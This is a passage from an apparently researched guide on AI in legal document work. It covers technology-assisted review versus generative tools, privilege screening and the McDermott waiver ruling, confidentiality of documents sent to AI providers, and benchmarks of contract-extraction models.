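The second row is less favourable to active learning than it looks. The 97.2% figure counts every document the software sent to reviewers as flagged. That is 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection, compared with about 22% for the generative tool. Precision would be around 9%. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that using the tool this way would probably be disproportionate. The 97.2% does show that the active-learning software found nearly all the responsive documents and that the contract lawyers then rejected many of them.

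Cormack and Grossman's stronger evidence comes from another method, scalable continuous active learning (S-CAL). Reviewers label a fixed sample, and the software uses those labels to rank the remaining documents and estimate its recall and precision at each possible cut-off. Cormack and Grossman trained it on the contract lawyers' labels for 2,000 documents, leaving out the expert's 1,000, and repeated this 20 times. On average, it roughly matched the generative tool, with or without the borderline documents. It took less than an hour to prepare and ran in eight seconds on ordinary hardware.

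S-CAL also gives lawyers finer control over the balance between recall and precision. The generative tool had only two practical settings, which were to include borderline documents or exclude them, and it didn't estimate the recall or precision of either. Cormack and Grossman couldn't compare prices because Relativity declined to tell them how much use a subscription covers or what it charges for additional use.

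Cormack and Grossman developed both continuous active learning and S-CAL, so they have a stake in this result too. They also ran the test after Redgrave had published its figures. But they adapted software they had released about ten years earlier, which left them less room to tailor it to this collection. Someone else should repeat the test on another case before a firm relies on the result.

### How often reviewers disagree

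Both sides measured recall against one expert's answers, and another expert might have answered differently. The expert himself changed 10 answers after seeing the tool's reasons. A review can therefore score badly because it was based on a different but reasonable reading of the definition. Similarly, Cormack and Grossman point out that if the lawyer who wrote the tool's instructions happened to understand "reckless disregard" as the expert did, the tool would score well for reasons that have little to do with its technology.

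A common measure of agreement is overlap, the number of documents that both reviewers marked responsive divided by the number that at least one of them marked responsive. It leaves out documents that both rejected, because there are so many that counting them would make any two reviewers seem to agree. The published figures imply that the expert marked 73 documents in the sample responsive, the contract lawyers marked about 124, and they had 48 in common. At least one of them marked 149, so the overlap is 48 ÷ 149, or 0.32.

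| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Expert and contract lawyers | 0.32 |
| Expert and generative tool, with borderline documents | 0.28 |
| Expert and generative tool, without borderline documents | 0.42 |
| Expert and S-CAL | 0.36 |
| Pairs of professional reviewers in earlier studies | 0.16–0.35 |
| One archivist judging the same documents at different times | 0.60–0.81 |

An overlap of 0.32 is near the top of the range for professional reviewers. The lowest figures, around 0.16, come from a study of documents that a company had produced for a US merger investigation. Two new teams each reviewed a set of these documents, and their decisions were compared with those of the original reviewers. In each comparison, only about one in six of the documents marked responsive by either side was marked responsive by both. The archivist was much more consistent but still contradicted himself fairly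 often.

Disagreement between reviewers makes very high recall figures hard to interpret. If two competent lawyers would each miss a third of the documents the other considers responsive, a tool that reaches 95% recall against one lawyer's judgments may only have matched that lawyer's habits. The disagreement also strengthens the case for software, because a firm that demands near-perfect agreement from a tool is asking for more than its own reviewers have ever achieved.

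One result in the table favours the generative tool, though Cormack and Grossman discuss it only briefly. With borderline documents left out, the tool agreed with the expert more closely than the contract lawyers or S-CAL did. The lawyers whose labels had trained S-CAL agreed with the expert slightly less closely than S-CAL did. A plausible explanation is that their careless mistakes partly cancelled out over 2,000 documents.

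### Where the savings came from

Redgrave's defenders can reasonably answer the charge that the figures aren't comparable by pointing out that a firm has to choose between whole ways of working. On this collection, one took 18 hours and found more of what the expert wanted than the other, which took 1,123 hours. Cameron thinks this shows that generative AI can beat one traditional active-learning workflow at yes-or-no decisions, but he rejects the broader claim that it is better than technology-assisted review (TAR).

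The reanalysis shows that most of the saving came from removing the contract lawyers' review, which a firm can do without a language model. Labelling 2,000 documents for S-CAL at two minutes each would take about 67 hours, 94% less than 1,123 hours. Removing that review also produced most of the gain in recall, because the contract lawyers were rejecting a third of the responsive documents. If a firm buys a generative tool but has the same people reread everything it flags, with the same understanding of the case, recall could still be only about 60%.

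The choice between the two methods then depends on the case. Written instructions have a clear advantage in a case with 5,000 documents, where labelling 2,000 of them would be 40% of the whole job. They also suit a case in which the definition of responsive keeps changing, and the tool gives reasons that a supervising lawyer can check. S-CAL looks better when the collection is so large that the price of running a language model adds up, or when the firm needs to set its recall fairly precisely. According to the legal services company Elevate (2026), its expert Jeremy Pickens argued in a discussion of the study that sampling and validation matter more to a defensible result than the choice of technology.

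All of this evidence comes from one case, with one team of reviewers and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid lawsuits also received heavy press coverage, so a language model may have learned about them in training. It would not have that help with a little-known case, such as a dispute over a dairy pump.

### Comparing the Florida study

The same tool appeared far more precise in the Florida study. With borderline documents left out, it had a precision of 84.7% at 83.9% recall, against Redgrave's 28.6% at 87.7%. An earlier draft of the Florida article gave the recall as 89%. The study didn't test active learning, so it doesn't show which method is better. Its reference answers are also somewhat weaker. Two lawyers who had led the original review divided the 1,600 documents between them and were told not to defer to the tool or the earlier labels, whereas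 Redgrave's expert worked blind.

Much of the difference in precision comes from richness, the share of documents that are responsive, which was 35% in the Florida sample and 7.3% in Redgrave's. The Florida tool wrongly flagged 85 of the 1,041 non-responsive documents, or 8.2%. In 1,000 documents with Redgrave's richness, the same error rates would produce about 61 correct flags and 76 false alarms, a precision of 45%. The rest of the gap may reflect Redgrave's harder definition and its inclusion of borderline documents.

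Cormack and Grossman doubt that low richness explains poor precision. They point to 2009 tests on 569,034 emails, in which TAR reached 67% to 88% precision although at most 1.5% of the emails were responsive. Both arguments can be right. False alarms are rare when most of the collection has nothing to do with the case, such as lunch plans and newsletters. But the Redgrave documents came from an opioid company's files, and the definition required the tool to separate documents about selling opioids from documents about selling them unlawfully.

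A firm may not get the same precision as either study, but it can estimate its own. Before the run, a lawyer labels a few hundred random documents to estimate the richness, which is the share of documents that are responsive. The firm then checks how many of the non-responsive ones the tool flags. If the richness is 2% and the tool wrongly flags 8% of the rest, about four out of five flagged documents will be false alarms, even if the tool finds every responsive document.

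## Protecting privileged and confidential material

After a firm finds the responsive documents, it still has to remove the privileged ones before giving the rest to the other side. If it misses some, the opponent may read the client's legal advice, and a court may decide that the client has waived privilege and can no longer keep that advice secret. Software can help with the screening, but the firm usually has to send the documents to another company's computers first, which creates another confidentiality risk.

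### Why privilege is harder to judge than relevance

Privilege depends on who is communicating and why, as well as on the words in a document. In American federal courts, a confidential communication between client and lawyer is privileged only if its purpose is legal advice. A related protection, the work product doctrine, covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare for a lawsuit.

Suppose the pump maker's files contain four emails with the same sentence: "Stop shipping the seal until we have tested it."

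| Sender and recipient | Purpose | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|
| Company lawyer to head of production | Answering a question about liability | Yes |
| Head of production to the warehouse | Running the factory | No |
| Company lawyer to a product committee she sits on | Making a business decision | Probably not |
| Head of production to an outside distributor, forwarding the lawyer's advice | Explaining a delay | Probably not any more |

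A program given only the sentence would treat all four alike. Adding the names helps only if the program also has information on which people are lawyers, whom they work for and in what capacity they were writing.

Whether a document can be withheld sometimes depends on facts that aren't in it. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) had to decide whether an employer in Michigan could withhold two reports of internal investigations. He read both reports privately and considered written declarations from two lawyers, then concluded that the company had prepared the reports for expected litigation and not as ordinary business. Software given only the reports, without the declarations, could not have determined this reliably.

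Firms have traditionally started with a keyword screen, and lawyers then read the documents it flags. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* (2021) lists "Legal", "Attorney", "Privilege" and "Counsel" as popular terms. Such a screen flags every email with a standard confidentiality footer, but it misses one that begins "Sarah thinks we'd lose", where Sarah is the company's lawyer. Gronvall and Keeling compared keywords with trained classifiers for this job in *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (2019). Classifiers haven't worked as well for privilege as for responsiveness, though, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), and many lawyers still have people read the documents one by one.

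### What generative tools add

In the Arnold & Porter article, a lawyer describes using Relativity's aiR for Privilege in an antitrust case with roughly 500,000 documents. The tool needed no written prompt, but a lawyer had to spend close to two weeks working out whether each law firm, lawyer and outside company in the documents was on the client's side, against it or neutral. The tool used that information to predict whether each document was privileged.

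It also gave reasons and sorted the documents into categories. The author made little use of the reasons but found the categories very useful for deciding what people should read. One category held emails to or from a lawyer that contained no apparent legal advice, another held documents with legal jargon but no apparent lawyer, and a third held borderline cases.

The review cost about 75% less than the author's estimate for having contract lawyers read everything, but that figure comes from a single matter. Arnold & Porter also gives no figure for the privileged documents that the tool missed, which a client would probably care about more than the price. The tool favours recall over precision, so it flagged many documents that needed a second look. Lawyers also sampled the documents it had classified as not privileged. Relativity charges for each document, so the tool can be poor value for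 very large collections. A firm can reduce the bill by running it only on the responsive documents, since the others aren't leaving the firm.

The list of people deserves a separate check. If someone lists one of the client's law firms on the wrong side, the tool may treat every email with that firm as safe to hand over. A much older kind of filter failed similarly in a case a New York federal court decided in August 2026.

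### The filter in United States v. McDermott

In 2022 the investment group Arena lent Max McDermott $10 million to expand two real estate companies. Arena later sued him, alleging that he had misused the money, and reported him to federal prosecutors. The prosecutors asked for relevant documents that weren't privileged, and in December 2024 Arena voluntarily gave them about 22,000. More than 5,400 of these were privileged, and Judge Subramanian ruled in *United States v. McDermott* that Arena had lost the privilege in all of them.

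Arena had given its outside lawyers a comprehensive list of privilege search terms, and the lawyers worked with a discovery company to find and withhold the documents that matched. But the lawyers also added an exception. If a document contained a privilege term and one of seven names, the discovery company was to mark it as not privileged. The seven included "McDermott", the names of his lawyers and the name of one of Arena's own lawyers. In effect, the filter was:

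Withhold if (any privilege term) AND NOT (any of the seven names)

The lawyers sensibly wanted the exception to release emails that Arena had sent to McDermott, which aren't privileged even if they contain the word "attorney". It did release them, but Arena had been in litigation with McDermott for more than two years, and its emails to its own lawyers about him also contained his name. A message asking "Can our attorney freeze McDermott's accounts?" would have gone to the prosecutors. About 1,900 of the documents were communications between Arena and the same outside lawyers who ran the privilege review.

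Subramanian pointed out that the lawyers could have searched for names only in each email's address fields. That would have withheld messages that merely mentioned McDermott, but the Arena lawyer's emails with Arena would still have been released because that lawyer's name was in the address fields.

Maura Grossman, the co-developer of continuous active learning, said in expert evidence for McDermott that the instruction reversed the standard approach. A privilege screen normally picks out documents to hold back, so a rule that is too broad leads to extra reading. Privileged documents were released because Arena's exception was too broad and picked out documents to release instead. The law firm Steptoe comments that the exception might have been reasonable as an intermediate step if lawyers had then evaluated the documents it caught.

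One of Arena's lawyers did ask for a sample of 50 "non-privileged" documents for a quick quality check. Arena showed the court the email but no statement from the lawyer that anyone had read the sample. With 24% of the documents privileged, a random sample of 50 should have included about 12 privileged ones, and the chance of it containing none is 0.76^50, or about one in a million. Subramanian concluded that the lawyer had either not done the check or lacked proper training or supervision. The only other explanation is that the sample wasn't random.

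A sample of 50 was therefore large enough to catch this mistake, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Grossman suggested sampling 2,400 documents for a production of this size.

| Share of production that is privileged | Privileged documents among 22,000 | Chance that a random 50 contains none | Chance that a random 2,400 contains none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | About 5,300 | One in a million | Practically zero |
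| 5% | 1,100 | 8% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 220 | 61% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 22 | 95% | 8% |

Arena's filter used keyword rules, not a language model, but any automated screen can fail the same way. One wrong instruction affects every document that fits it, whereas a contract lawyer who misreads an email makes a single mistake. Because the error repeats, it is easy to find if somebody looks. Searching the outgoing documents for the outside law firm's email addresses would have taken minutes and should have turned up many of the 1,900 communications. A firm that screens with a language model should run that search too, since it doesn't depend on the model being right. The firm should also record who read the sample and what they found, because Arena could prove only that someone had asked for one.

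### Rule 502 and orders that prevent waiver

Congress added Rule 502 to the Federal Rules of Evidence in 2008, partly because privilege review had become expensive. In minutes published by U.S. Courts, the committee that drafted the rule noted that lawyers were spending a great deal of time protecting documents their clients didn't care about. Lawyers did this because if they disclosed even one privileged document by mistake, the client could lose the privilege for the whole subject, in other lawsuits as well.

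Rule 502(b) covers disclosures made in a federal case or to a federal agency. The client keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the client took reasonable steps to prevent it, and the client promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. All three conditions must be met, so Arena couldn't make up for poor prevention by demanding its documents back within 24 hours of hearing from the prosecutors.

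Arena argued that it had taken reasonable steps by hiring lawyers, supplying the search terms, having the searches run and sending a cover letter saying that any accidental disclosure was not a waiver. Subramanian accepted that each step was reasonable, but he read the rule as requiring "steps that are reasonable in the aggregate". Arena's position was weaker because it had faced no deadline and didn't have to produce anything. It also couldn't excuse itself by blaming the people it had hired.

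Arena also argued that the privileged documents were only 2.42% of everything it had collected. The judge instead divided by the number of documents produced, which gives 24%. According to Grossman, the figure is typically well below 1% when lawyers sample and check properly. But a rate below 1% isn't always safe. Subramanian cited an earlier case in which a court found waiver after a company disclosed about 200 privileged documents out of 70,000, or 0.3%. The proportion alone doesn't decide whether privilege is waived, but a high one suggests poor precautions.

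A firm can avoid most of this argument by getting a court order in advance. Under *Rule 502*(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a federal court may order that disclosure connected with the case before it does not waive privilege, and the order also holds in other federal and state proceedings. Such an order can apply "irrespective of the care taken by the disclosing party", according to the rule's explanatory note, quoted in McGuireWoods' *The Strange History of Rule 502 and Selective Waivers*. An agreement between the two sides binds only them unless a court adopts it, so someone else suing the same client could still argue that the client had waived privilege.

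A 502(d) order makes a large difference to a firm that relies on software. Under 502(b), the firm has to show that its screening was reasonable, which may mean defending its instructions and samples against an expert like Grossman. With a well-drafted 502(d) order, it only has to identify the privileged document and ask for it back. The order should state that the amount of care taken is irrelevant, or the parties may still argue about it. It can also cover deliberate disclosure. Crowell & Moring's *Court Invokes FRE 502(d) to Permit Intentional Production of Privileged Materials* (2012) describes an order that let a company knowingly hand over documents it considered privileged. The judge was dismayed that the company had only just discovered the rule, after two years of disputes that the rule might have prevented.

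A 502(d) order can't make opposing lawyers forget what they have read, so the most sensitive documents, such as the trial lawyers' own assessments of the case, still need a human reader. The order also requires a pending federal case. Arena produced its documents nine months before prosecutors charged McDermott, so no judge in that prosecution could have protected them beforehand. Documents that a client volunteers to investigators therefore need more careful screening than documents produced under an order.

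### What happens to documents sent to a provider

Cloud services create another risk, because the client's documents leave the firm's control well before any go to the other side. The firm uploads them to a review platform, which sends the text of each one to a language model, often on another company's servers. Each company involved may keep a copy.

Lawyers' duty of confidentiality to their clients covers far more than privilege does. The pump maker's test results and price lists aren't privileged, but its lawyers still can't share them freely. Before uploading anything, the firm needs to know how long each company keeps the documents and the model's answers, whether it trains models on them, which employees and subcontractors can see them, and whether the firm can have them deleted. Arnold & Porter adds that the firm should consider whether to tell the client.

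Retaining a document and training a model on it are separate matters. A language model doesn't normally learn from a document while reading it, but the provider keeps a copy and may later use it to train a new version of the model. Deleting the copy before then keeps the document out of the new version. After training, the document's influence is mixed with that of a vast amount of other text, and nobody can simply remove it. A provider that promises not to train on documents may still store copies to investigate misuse, and a court could order it to hand them over.

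A provider's terms depend heavily on the type of account. DLA Piper's *Are AI-generated documents protected from discovery* (2026) describes public tools as consumer products, often free or cheap. Enterprise contracts typically prohibit the provider from training on the customer's data and require it to keep that data separate from other customers'. Goodwin (2026) notes that many providers sell both kinds of tool under the same or similar names, with very different terms. A firm's contract for a chatbot doesn't protect a client's letter if an associate pastes it into a personal account with the same chatbot.

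A firm can also run a model on its own computers and send nothing out. Larooij and Graus (2026), in *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, tested this on a privilege that protects a government's internal deliberations. Because public bodies often can't send unreleased files to an outside cloud service, Larooij and Graus classified individual sentences with Qwen3.5 9B, a model small enough for consumer hardware. The best version used a prompt with instructions to reason step by step and examples based on earlier errors. It beat the classifiers from previous work on recall and on a combined score that gives recall extra weight. Attorney-client privilege depends more on who people are, so the result may not carry over, but it suggests that a firm with very sensitive documents has an alternative to the cloud.

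### Heppner, Warner and the question of waiver

In February 2026, American courts began to address whether giving privileged material to an AI provider waives the privilege. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude on his own initiative to prepare about 31 documents on his possible defence. He later shared them with his lawyers. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor the work product doctrine protected the documents.

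Rakoff reasoned that Claude isn't a lawyer and that Heppner hadn't used it at his lawyers' direction. The exchanges also weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time let the company train on users' inputs and disclose data to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff added in a footnote that if Heppner had typed in anything privileged, he had waived the privilege by sharing it.

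Much of this doesn't apply to a law firm that reviews documents on a contracted platform. Rakoff said that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as something like a professional who can assist lawyers without breaking privilege. His point about the privacy policy would also be weaker if the contract prohibited training on the firm's documents and disclosing them. But he decided neither question, and he gave the involvement of a third party as a separate reason for finding no confidentiality. In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call the ruling flawed and suggest that, by its logic, a defendant who used an AI translator would lose privilege.

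On the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, Patti reached a different result in the Michigan employment case. The plaintiff, representing herself, had used ChatGPT to prepare her case, and the employer demanded everything about her use of AI. Patti refused, mainly because the plaintiff's materials were work product. A party waives that protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way that makes it likely to reach one, and Patti wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons". *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts in Texas and New York followed the same approach in June, and it describes *Heppner* as the lone outlier.

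That count offers law firms limited reassurance, because the later cases protect notes and analysis that people made for their own lawsuits. A document review consists mostly of the client's emails, and the privileged ones usually depend on attorney-client privilege, which is easier to lose. Patti cited the rule that voluntary disclosure to a third party generally waives that privilege, so *Warner* is a poor justification for putting a client's letters from its lawyers into a public chatbot. Lawyers' instructions to a review tool have a stronger claim to protection, because a California federal court treated lawyers' prompts as work product in 2024, according to the National Law Review's *AI, eDiscovery, and Privilege* (2026).

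In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), the Upper Tribunal warned English lawyers that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Doing so, it added, might justify referring a lawyer to the regulator. An immigration adviser in the case had admitted pasting emails to clients into ChatGPT to improve them and uploading government decision letters to summarise them.

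The tribunal was mainly dealing with fake case citations. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the passage as a comment, though the first by an English court or tribunal on this point. In *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, the barrister Peter Fields argues that lawyers should read the passage in light of what happens to an uploaded document. The objection has force, because the public can't see a chat in a private account, even if the provider keeps a copy. "Open-source" is also the wrong term, because it normally describes software that anyone can download and run, which can be the most private option. The tribunal did not object to AI as such. It named Microsoft Copilot as suitable for summarising, and said that legal software was of enormous benefit in large disclosure exercises.

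### Court orders on AI tools

A client can consent to its lawyers using AI on its own documents, but not on the other side's. When a firm receives an opponent's documents in discovery, a protective order often limits what the firm may do with them. In March 2026, two American courts added rules on AI to such orders.

In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, people living near a Kansas chemical plant sued its owners and operators. A protective order already barred the parties from putting confidential documents into public AI tools. Boehning and Toal (2026) explain in *Court Extends Protective Order's AI Restrictions to All Discovery Materials* that the court extended the ban to every document either side produced. The court accepted that nobody can realistically retrieve a document from a public tool that has learned from it. It also thought companies would produce more documents and redact less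 if they knew their files wouldn't end up in such a tool. The residents objected that the danger was speculative and that the ban would raise their costs, but they gave no figures. According to Mealey's *Judge Amends Protective Order On Use Of AI Tools* (2026), a party must also give written notice before using any AI tool on discovery material.

Magistrate Judge Dominguez Braswell's order in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026) covers only confidential documents and sets out what a provider's contract must contain. The provider may not store or use the documents to train or improve its model. It may share them only where the service depends on it, and only with companies under equally strict obligations. It must also delete them on request, and the party using the tool must keep written evidence of these terms. Akin's *Federal Courts Issue Diverging Rulings on the Use of Generative AI* (2026) says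 courts are requiring "zero data retention", but the order's terms are less strict, since a provider can keep documents for purposes other than training or improving its model until someone asks it to delete them.

Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that her conditions would rule out most free and cheap tools, which puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. For a law firm, the conditions are a useful minimum when choosing a provider, even without such an order. Sidley's *Generative AI in Discovery* recommends that orders describe the safeguards and avoid naming products. The employer's draft in *Morgan* shows why, since it listed Bard, which Google had already renamed Gemini.

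Firms also need to record which documents they put into which tool. Dominguez Braswell made the plaintiff name any AI platform he had used for confidential documents, and the Texas court made a litigant identify every discovery document it had shared with ChatGPT. Using an AI tool may also breach an older protective order that never mentions AI. The original order in *Morgan* prohibited disclosure in general terms, and Dominguez Braswell thought that sending documents to a provider that stored them might already have broken it.

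## Reviewing contracts

Software sellers use "contract review" for three different jobs: extracting specified terms from many contracts, flagging risks in due diligence, and marking up a draft against a playbook. A tool that does one of these well may do another badly, and researchers have tested tools much more thoroughly on some jobs than on others.

### One clause, three jobs

Suppose one of the 600 shop leases contains this term: "The Tenant may not undergo a Change of Control without the Landlord's written consent." The buyer is acquiring the holding company that owns the tenant, so the tenant's own shares won't be transferred. The reviewer's conclusion about whether the buyer needs the landlord's consent will depend on how much of the paperwork the reviewer has read.

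| What the reviewer has read | Consent needed? |
|---|---|
| The consent clause alone | Apparently yes |
| Also the definition, 30 pages earlier: "a transfer of more than half the shares in the Tenant" | No |
| Also an amendment signed four years later, adding "or in any company that controls the Tenant" | Yes |

A reviewer who reads only the clause gets the right answer by luck, and would get the wrong answer for a lease with the same definition but no amendment.

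For extraction, the reviewer only records the clause, the definition and the amendment, with page numbers. In due diligence, someone also has to work out whether this purchase triggers the clause, how much the lease matters, and what to do about it. Playbook review happens before a lease is signed. The chain is negotiating for a new shop and the landlord's draft contains the clause, so the reviewer has to decide whether the chain can accept it and, if not, reword it.

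*RagHarnessDebugger* (Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues, 2026) points out that one clause often states a general obligation while another clause in the same contract limits it or adds exceptions. This is a particular problem for tools that search a contract and give the language model only a few relevant passages. Giving the model the whole contract fixes that, but it doesn't help with an amendment saved as a separate file.

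### Extracting terms from many contracts

A firm should first combine each lease with its amendments in date order. It then has to replace "Is there a change-of-control clause?" with questions that have definite answers, such as which events require consent, whether they include the sale of a parent company, and whether the landlord can refuse for any reason. The software also needs an option to report that the lease contains no such term, or it may return a guess.

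*From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a system that German researchers are building with the law firm GÖRG. Its model labels each answer as exact (copied from the document), inferred or not found, and quotes the supporting text with its page number. An ordinary program then searches the document for the quotation and highlights it if it finds it. Lawyers can check the exact answers quickly and spend more time on the other two kinds. LEXI splits long documents into overlapping sections, sends each to the model separately, and has the model reconcile the results. If a clause is on page 33 and its definition is on page 3, the two may fall in different sections, and a correct answer could then depend entirely on the reconciling step.

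The oldest evidence is on extraction. *Better Call GPT* (2024) compared language models with junior lawyers and outsourced reviewers at finding issues in procurement contracts. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier study, report in *A Few Good Clauses* that the models were at least as accurate as the people, as well as faster and cheaper. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models are long obsolete.

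In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a broader comparison of four legal AI products with lawyers. About eight law firms supplied questions, documents and model answers. An outside provider found average lawyers to do the same work, without telling them it was for a study.

| Task | Lawyers | Best product |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting terms | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
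| Summarising | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Redlining (marking up contracts) | 79.7% | 65.0% or 59.4% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Building chronologies | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Researching US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

Two of the four products beat the lawyers at extraction, by 4 and 2 points. The published uncertainty is about 3 points either way on each score, so chance could explain the lead. Knowing what kinds of mistakes the products made is more useful to a firm than the scores. Every product could copy out a clause headed "Assignment" when asked for the assignment clause. When asked for all the text on disclaimers of warranties, which was spread over three clauses, each product found at least one clause, but none found all three. The hardest question required 40 items from three credit agreements.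 CoCounsel got 61.7% of them right, and the lawyers got 39.2%.

Some of the larger gaps in the table are partly due to how the answers were marked. The lawyers tended to write short answers and lost points for what they left out. For example, they correctly said that a client could end a contract for breach but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first. The products' scores also warrant caution. Vendors could withdraw from any task before publication, and LexisNexis, Harvey and vLex each withdrew from at least one. A language model marked the answers, and at least one vendor was a customer of Vals AI.

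Harvey has since compared its own product with lawyers on more than 4,000 data points. *Contract Intelligence* (de la Roche, 2025) reports that lawyers working with the software routinely outscored lawyers or the software alone by 5% or more. Harvey's own staff settled disagreements about the right answers, so an outside marker might have found a different gap.

Models and lawyers also made different kinds of mistakes. When a lease required consent to an assignment, a model might list both consent and notice as requirements, because asking for consent involves giving notice. Models also made assumptions about agreements they hadn't seen. This is the more dangerous error for a change-of-control question, since the lease may rely on a definition in a master agreement in another folder. Lawyers noticed when information was missing, but they made one-off slips such as swapping the buyer and the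 seller.

*A Few Good Clauses* is the most detailed recent test of extraction by software alone. The legal software company Onit compared its small specialised model, Olava Extract, with five large general-purpose models on 24 public contracts. At least two lawyers labelled each contract, and a senior lawyer settled their disagreements. The models had to find 26 kinds of information, with 508 labelled items across the contracts.

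| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 81.2% | 87.4% | 0.842 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 78.3% | 86.0% | 0.820 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 86.2% | 0.817 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 85.5% | 0.796 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.3% | 89.8% | 0.783 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 90.2% | 0.779 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. Olava Extract's lead of 0.022 is too small to mean much with 24 contracts, and Lincoln and colleagues didn't test whether it could be due to chance. The results suggest that a small model can roughly match large ones on this job. A firm can also run such a model on its own computers, and Olava Extract cost the least per contract.

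Scores varied widely between terms. All six models scored above 0.92 on governing law, but none scored above 0.48 on the annual value of the contract. A firm therefore needs the score for the term it is looking for, rather than the average. Change of control wasn't one of the 26 terms, and the closest to it was assignment, where scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.96.

The contracts were also unusually complete, because Onit used only those in which a first pass had found at least 22 of the 26 terms. The test therefore shows little about how often a model invents a clause that isn't there, which would matter if half the leases had no consent clause. Onit also left amendments for later work. Newer versions of the general models have since come out, and they may score higher.

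### Why individual answers matter

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its individual answers change. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) showed this with ten models and 123 confidentiality agreements. For each agreement, the models judged whether the text supported, contradicted or didn't mention each of 17 statements, such as one about whether the recipient could copy confidential information. When the models answered all 17 at once, they got between 74% and 83% right.

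The researchers then chose one statement from each of 30 agreements and asked the model about it in four ways, keeping the agreement and the correct answer the same. The model saw the statement alone, saw all 17 statements but answered only that one, answered all 17 with that one first, or answered all 17 with that one last. They ran each version three times per agreement, which gave 90 answers per version.

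GPT-5.6 Terra got 75 of the 90 right both when it answered only the chosen statement and when it answered all 17, but seven of its answers differed. Three went from wrong to right, three went from right to wrong, and one changed to a different wrong answer. If the same rates applied to the 600 leases, a second run would change about 47 answers. About 20 would become right and another 20 would become wrong, so the reported accuracy would stay the same. These rates are rough because the seven changes involved only five agreements.

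Suppose a law firm runs the software on 600 leases and its lawyers check a sample of the answers. The client then asks about rent reviews too, so somebody adds a question and runs everything again. The old test result still looks valid, but about 20 answers that were right are now wrong, and nobody has checked them. These errors matter even if average accuracy is unchanged, because each landlord will enforce a particular lease.

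The firm can avoid most of this by settling its questions before the final run and keeping the output from that run. If it has to run the software again, it should compare the two sets of answers and have a lawyer read every lease where they differ. Reading those 47 or so leases, 8% of the total, would catch all 20 that the second run newly got wrong.

However, comparing runs doesn't catch mistakes a model makes every time. In a further test on the other 93 agreements, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 of them, and six of those answers were wrong. Taking a majority vote of three answers therefore helped very little. It changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.4 points across the four models in that test, at three times the cost.

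Similarly, software asked to correct its own answers can spoil right ones. In Dechtiar and colleagues' tests on the same kind of agreement, their first system turned right answers into wrong ones at a rate of 4–5%. They reduced this to about 1% after tracing the causes, which they could not have located from an accuracy figure alone.

Newer versions of several of the ten models are available and may answer more consistently. A firm can test this on its own questions by running the same 50 leases twice and counting the answers that differ.

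### Flagging risks in due diligence

In due diligence, the seller puts its documents in a data room, now usually an online folder. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026) describes teams of specialist lawyers working through hundreds or thousands of files and compiling a memo. The buyer uses the memo to negotiate the price, the seller's promises about the business, and the consents it needs before completing the deal.

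LEXI first sorts every document into one of 72 types, such as leases or loan agreements, and notes which of the seller's companies it concerns. A lawyer can correct the type or company before the software answers the questions set for that type. Lawyers then check the answers, rate the risks and add recommendations. Finally, the software arranges the findings into a draft report, and it is instructed not to change the lawyers' ratings.

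An error in the sorting carries through to the later stages. If the software files the lease amendment under miscellaneous correspondence, it won't apply the lease questions to that document. Hübers and colleagues tested the sorting on 149 documents from two real German deals. In its best configuration, GPT-5.4 sorted about 98% of one set and 95% of the other correctly, misfiling about five documents in all.

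The later stages have had much less testing. An expert checked 41 extracted answers and found them all correct, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be as high as 7%. The researchers haven't formally evaluated the reports yet. Matching amendments to their agreements is still a planned feature, so a lawyer would have to connect the shop lease's amendment to the clause.

Even perfect extraction would miss some risks. Pereyra's examples include a missing file, such as proof that the company owns or leases an important office, and problems that appear only when several documents are read together. The importance of a clause also depends on the deal. A change-of-control right in a million-dollar contract might stop one deal but be only an inconvenience in another.

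Harvey has therefore built tests for AI agents, systems that work through a task in many steps by opening files, running searches and writing documents. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task much like the lease problem. An agent has to find the change-of-control clauses in a data room for an invented $458 million purchase and write a memo for the board. The eight important contracts are mixed in with other files and define a change of control in conflicting ways. The agent must meet all 57 marking criteria, which cover nine planted issues.

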